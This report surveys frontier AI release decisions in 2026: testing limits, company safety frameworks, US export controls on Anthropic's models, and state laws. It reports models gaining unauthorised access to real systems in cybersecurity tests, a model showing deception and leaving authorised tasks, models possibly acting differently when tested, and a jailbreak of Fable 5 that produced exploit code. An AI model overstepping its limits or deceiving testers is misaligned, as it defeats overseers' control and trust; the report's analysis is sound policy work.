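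A release decision depends heavily on these harder questions, such as how the model will act in situations nobody thought to test and whether it will behave well when no grader is present. Lower scores for deception and sycophancy are welcome, but they don't settle either question. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a particular failure may only teach a model what graders reward in that setting. If so, its scores could improve without its behavior changing much elsewhere.

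Slow harms are also hard to measure before release. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies design their tests around a typical adult user and aim to confirm that a product is ready to launch. A teenager's growing dependence on an AI companion would take months to appear, so a test of individual answers could miss it. Williams and Scurrell suggest measures such as how long users take to end a conversation and whether time with the AI replaces time with other people. A company could try these with volunteers before release, but most of the evidence would have to come later.

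Companies could close some of the gap between research and release practice without new science. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where organisations haven't applied what experts already agree on. A company could already ask each test question several times in different wordings and publish the share of questions that the model answers correctly every time. It could also report the results of behaviour tests separately for cases in which the model did and didn't appear to detect that it was being tested. But no company can yet show that a model with good scores would behave equally well when it isn't being graded.

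### Faults that tests have caught

Imperfect tests still find real faults. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A model that deceives its testers can deceive and sometimes will, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Honest answers during testing don't establish that the model will be honest with everyone else.

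Anthropic's tests also gave some warning of the problems with its models in the summer of 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported its own incident five days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards.

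Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, posed "very low alignment risk". Anthropic published the card six days before the first disclosure. Although the tests had already found the faults, it raised its estimate of the risk only after it learned what the models had done on the real internet.

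## The release thresholds AI companies set for themselves

For most frontier models, the company that built the model decides whether a worrying test result should delay it, under a framework the company wrote itself. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

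### How a framework works

Most frameworks have the same five steps. The examples here come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

1. The company names a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's is giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.
2. It tests its models for that ability.
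3. If a model has the ability, the company applies matching safeguards. For this one, Anthropic filters dangerous requests and answers, exempts only trusted users from the filters, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and guards the weights against theft.
4. Someone senior decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic this is the chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.
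5. The company publishes its reasoning. Anthropic issues a system card with a new model, as well as its regular risk reports.

Setting a release threshold in advance helps because the company writes the rule before it knows how a model will do in the tests, and before it has told customers when to expect the model. But it helps only if the rule is clear enough that a model could fail it, and hard for the company to change afterwards.

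### Five frameworks compared

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Company | Dangers covered | What holds a model back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | A duty to delay, but only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
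| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" ability without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case | Internal councils |
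| Meta (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | A leadership team |
| xAI (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Answering 1 in 20 or more forbidden requests, or lying in half or more of the cases in an honesty test | Staff whom xAI designates as "risk owners" |

Anthropic is the only one of the five companies without a separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines a catastrophe differently in two documents. Its main document, the Preparedness Framework, concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws in California and Europe. This second document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from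 one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients would therefore count as a catastrophe under the second document but probably not under the first.

Most of the thresholds depend on words such as "significant", which leave a lot to the judgment of the people applying them. xAI's numbers are easier to check, but they are lenient. A model could pass while answering just under 1 in 20 forbidden requests. At that rate, someone who tries 14 different wordings has about an even chance of getting an answer, if each attempt is independent. A model could also pass the honesty test while lying in 45% of its cases.

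#### Models used inside the company

Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those the company has already reported on. Staff may be using the model in the meantime. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that only its own staff use. It also has a "critical" level of ability, above "high", at which safeguards must be in place during development. Google wants a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and Meta restricts its riskiest models to a small group of researchers. xAI's two numerical limits apply to deployment.

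#### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must establish that the danger has changed, announce that it is relaxing them, and still protect the public better than the other developer does. Google stated in the February 2025 version of its policy that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta stops development of models in its highest risk category, but the category covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer in that category.

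### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy set required safeguards for each level of ability, and that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them.

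On 24 February Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic won't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a remark Semafor quotes from TIME, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

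Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it might become harmful, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent measures, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

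Three commitments that depend on competitors have replaced the promise. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a model that could automate most of its research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If its competitors are close but can all make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic must match them, and delay until it does.
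- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a delay if competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do little good then, while its critics think a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

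Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a prediction of what one company can achieve by stopping alone. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. As a partial check on this, the policy says the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

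The new policy also introduced the risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on. One specific goal, set in February with a deadline of January 2027, was to find jailbreaks for its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' results. A goal like this can lead to useful work, but missing it wouldn't delay a model's release.

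### A threshold that was hard to define

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such rules can be to write. Anthropic worries that models could speed up the development of their successors so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had reached the threshold it then used. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published its new policy with a new definition, which it revised in April and again in July.

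Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms, it would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

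The July revision settled how to treat a case in which AI tools double the speed of research but a chip shortage halves it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might well continue without speeding up. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research without the company crossing that part of the threshold.

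METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts Anthropic's August conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report, disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. It thought the models Anthropic had in July could plausibly have crossed it already.

On 9 November Anthropic said in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card concerned one model, while the filing relied on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

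Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. But crossing the threshold no longer stops anything by itself. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to do more security research, log all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model over the threshold and has significant redactions. It has a duty to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make strong arguments for safety and it hasn't yet matched them. A clear lead may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

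### What held models back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models. The table lists the main decisions and the reasons given for them.

| When | Company | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run | An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test |
| By September | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models in cybersecurity tests |
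| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Released Claude Mythos 5.2 | It judged the model to be below its higher biology threshold |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's August pause is the clearest example of a capability threshold taking effect. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had found that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. At the critical level, OpenAI's framework applies to development as well as release. But OpenAI also decided that the framework was out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it began rewriting its rules while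 tightening limits on what models could access during research.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's 2025 framework set capability thresholds for three dangers, and misalignment was not among them, so the company was applying an additional standard. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

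In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But about two weeks later it disclosed a several-week pause in some AI training, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that staff whom Anthropic had moved to security work could return to their usual jobs only after their teams met set criteria.

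Amodei announced the longer delay on 30 November and said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

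Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve the next one, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This rule covers internal deployment, which release standards usually address least. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

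These decisions make it hard to argue that competition always overrides caution. Anthropic delayed its next model within two weeks of its stock market debut, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay. But both of Anthropic's pauses are voluntary, and it can end them at any time. Its recent conduct is a better guide than its published thresholds for predicting what would lead it to delay its next model.

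#### The biology threshold

The decision on Mythos 5.2 depended on a published threshold. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred relevant specialists in the world. Teams using Mythos 5.2 scored poorly for feasibility in Anthropic's test, and the company judged that the model did not reach the threshold.

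The policy doesn't set a score that would have been too high. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It used to specify the tests, but they changed too often, so in 2024 it began requiring a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold instead. This makes it easier to use the best available evidence, but it also makes it harder to show that Anthropic's conclusion is wrong.

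Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer to guard against sudden jumps in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that tests like Anthropic's would catch such jumps in advance. The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would still be below the danger level. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to know whether the buffer was there. Without a buffer, a company may learn that a model has reached the danger level only after building it.

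### Critics and replies

The company that writes one of these frameworks also applies it and can amend it. Anthropic has made several changes that made its obligations easier to meet. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, about a week before it first put that standard into effect. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, rather than a few employees stealing the weights. Anthropic published its reasons, and each is plausible, but it didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to make the changes.

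Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more wouldn't solve this, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Outside testers usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check a company's decision-making as well as its models. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions.

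On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pauses. *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

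Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful company at the front of the industry shows that safer practices are possible and puts pressure on others to copy them. For example, he says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

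Amodei's account of recruitment may well be accurate, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic speeds up the AI race. Both sides' arguments depend on how fast AI would have advanced without the company, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

OpenAI, by contrast, said in June that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI thus accepts much of the criticism of self-written rules, but leaves open what it should do until governments act.

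### The comparison with cars

An American car maker also certifies its own product, but it doesn't write the standard. If a car needs 75 metres to stop and the limit is 70, the maker has to improve the brakes. If the maker had set the limit itself, it could decide that 70 metres was a poor measure of safe braking and replace it. It might be right, but buyers couldn't easily tell whether the new measure was better or just easier to meet. Anthropic's repeated changes to its threshold for automated research raise the same problem.

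Outsiders can repeat a car's brake test but not Anthropic's judgement that a model's benefits justify its risks, because so much of that judgement rests on private evidence and on how the company weighs it.

Like AI companies, car makers sell some products that no standard covers, such as automated driving systems. Regulators can't yet write a good test for a frontier model's alignment, so a framework written by the company is better than none, and it gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Companies could still give up the power to change their rules on their own. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support", and to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. If companies adopted a shared standard, none of them could loosen it privately just before a launch, though together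 they would still be writing the rules for their own products.

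## What governments now require before an AI model is released

No American law requires a company to get government permission before releasing a frontier model. Federal testing is voluntary, and state laws mostly require companies to publish their own rules. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to shut them off for everyone.

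The European Union imposes binding duties on the makers of the largest models, but doesn't approve the models in advance. China comes closest to pre-market approval. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Regime | Must an outsider test the model? | Can anyone stop the release? | By what standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testing | No, the company chooses | No | A classified test determines which models qualify; there is no public pass mark |
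| US export controls | No | The Commerce Department can block access by foreigners | None published for AI models |
| California | No | No | The company's own published framework |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Usually, if the company has signed a voluntary code | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Limits that the company sets, following the code's outline |
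| China, services for the public | The company can test its own model; officials review the results | Yes, the internet regulator | A national standard with pass marks, mainly about content |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Government researchers can test these companies' models before and after release, but they can't delay a launch.

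Voluntary testing can still make a model safer, because a company may fix what the testers find. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

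President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June that allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it more widely, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled because he disliked the text, which was then revised. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

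The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to design a process with three steps, all of them optional for the developer:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
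2. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the developer can launch before the 30 days are over, even if the government hasn't finished testing. The FDA also has 30 days to review a plan for a first human trial, but it can forbid the trial. Under the June order, officials who found a serious problem could only ask the developer to fix it.

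The order also covers only one kind of danger. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

Trump's order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

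On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

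Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

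Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as the most significant American government intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

#### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic objected that the Amazon researchers had got very little out of the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also asked eight other models to write code to exploit the one vulnerability, and all eight succeeded, including a small Anthropic model and a Chinese model. If that is right, denying an attacker access to Fable 5 would have made almost no difference to this attack.

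Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even a harmless bypass is evidence that a filter has gaps, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a worse one. Anthropic expected that people would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It argued that the same was true of every company's models and that a rule against any bypass would therefore stop all new releases.

The bypass also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

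#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to more than 100 American institutions, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, after officials asked it to hold back the full launch. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process it could use again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

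Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

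Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, including ordinary debugging.

### Can using a chatbot be an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before treated an AI model as the controlled item, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

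The letter relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason.

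Both powers apply to exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a question over the internet and get an answer, but the weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the underlying technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

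The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving someone access to the model also gives them some of the technology. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unlikely to persuade a court, because export rules already treat a similar case differently. Handing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to something like that code.

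The order's breadth is harder to defend, because the military intelligence rule concerns a limited set of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

### The missing standard

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction.

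A published release standard would have settled most of these questions in advance. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a "transparent, fair, clear" process for doing so. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could hardly tell from that statement whether its own model would pass.

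Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports his main points:

- The department acted on its own evaluation of the risk. A member of Congress had asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, and Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".
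- The assessment of models was a job for CAISI, elsewhere in the department.
- An is-informed letter doesn't need the review by several departments that an ordinary licence application gets, and this one had no such review.
- More regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

The need to act quickly is a reasonable defence of the original letter, because officials who believe that a widely available model can help foreign spies break into computer systems can't spend a year writing a rule. A department spokesman also pointed out that the government had resolved its main concerns about Mythos 5 in two weeks. But urgency doesn't explain why the government still hadn't published a standard months later.

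CAISI's part in the decision is also puzzling, because Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The letter may still have been justified, since strong safeguards might be too weak for such a capable model, but the government would need to explain how strong they have to be.

The lack of a standard matters more because of a dispute between the government and Anthropic earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. This doesn't show that the dispute influenced the June decision, but the department could easily have answered the suspicion that it did if it had been applying a published test to every developer.

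#### How voluntary is voluntary?

Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order. A company that refuses an early review therefore risks a licence requirement after launch, when a shutdown would hurt its customers. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that companies already take the risk seriously.

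Cooperating with the government does not guarantee access either. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and, according to Reuters, had its approval, but lost access three days after launch. American developers therefore face some of the uncertainty of an approval system without a formal approval to rely on.

#### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Its draft has four criteria:

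- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because older models could do the same things. It might score higher on effort, because it apparently took little more than asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. A scale like this would at least show what officials and a company disagree about, but not how high a score should be before a government steps in.

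### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House completed the voluntary process by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then showed the framework to a group of companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September.

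Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the White House meetings, who say the framework covers models that are closed (their weights are not public), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

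The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This addresses a problem in the Boeing 737 MAX case, where the FAA best understood an early version of software that Boeing later changed. It also means the government may see a model only after the company's staff have been using it internally for months.

Leaving out open models is a strange choice from a safety point of view. A company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. The exclusion may make little practical difference for now, because the best open models come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. But if an American company published the weights of a very capable model, the process would not cover it.

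There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA worries about most. Driving examiners don't announce the route in advance either, but learner drivers know which rules the examiner will apply and who decides whether they have passed. The White House could publish the same information about the AI tests without revealing any of the questions.

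### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a safety accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President Vance presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

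The accord is voluntary and originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
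| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will be ready |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies and the government also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese article based on Semafor's reporting.

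This could still improve on current practice if the auditors get the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. An auditor with less access might check only that a safety team exists and holds meetings.

### Who the government's testers answer to

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

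The centre's position in government has changed too. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official cited coordination problems. In November the Associated Press found that staff were already reporting informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

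Closer ties to the White House might help the testers get their warnings heard. Those ties also make it easier for a president to press the testers to play down a problem at a company he favours or exaggerate one at a company he is quarrelling with. Presidents choose the head of the FDA too, but FDA reviewers apply published standards, and the agency publishes much of its reasoning when it approves a new drug. If a testing centre publishes neither its tests nor its results, outsiders have no way to notice such pressure.

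### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires state approval before a release. The laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). Bailey thinks this is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a developer must:

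- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in one incident;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
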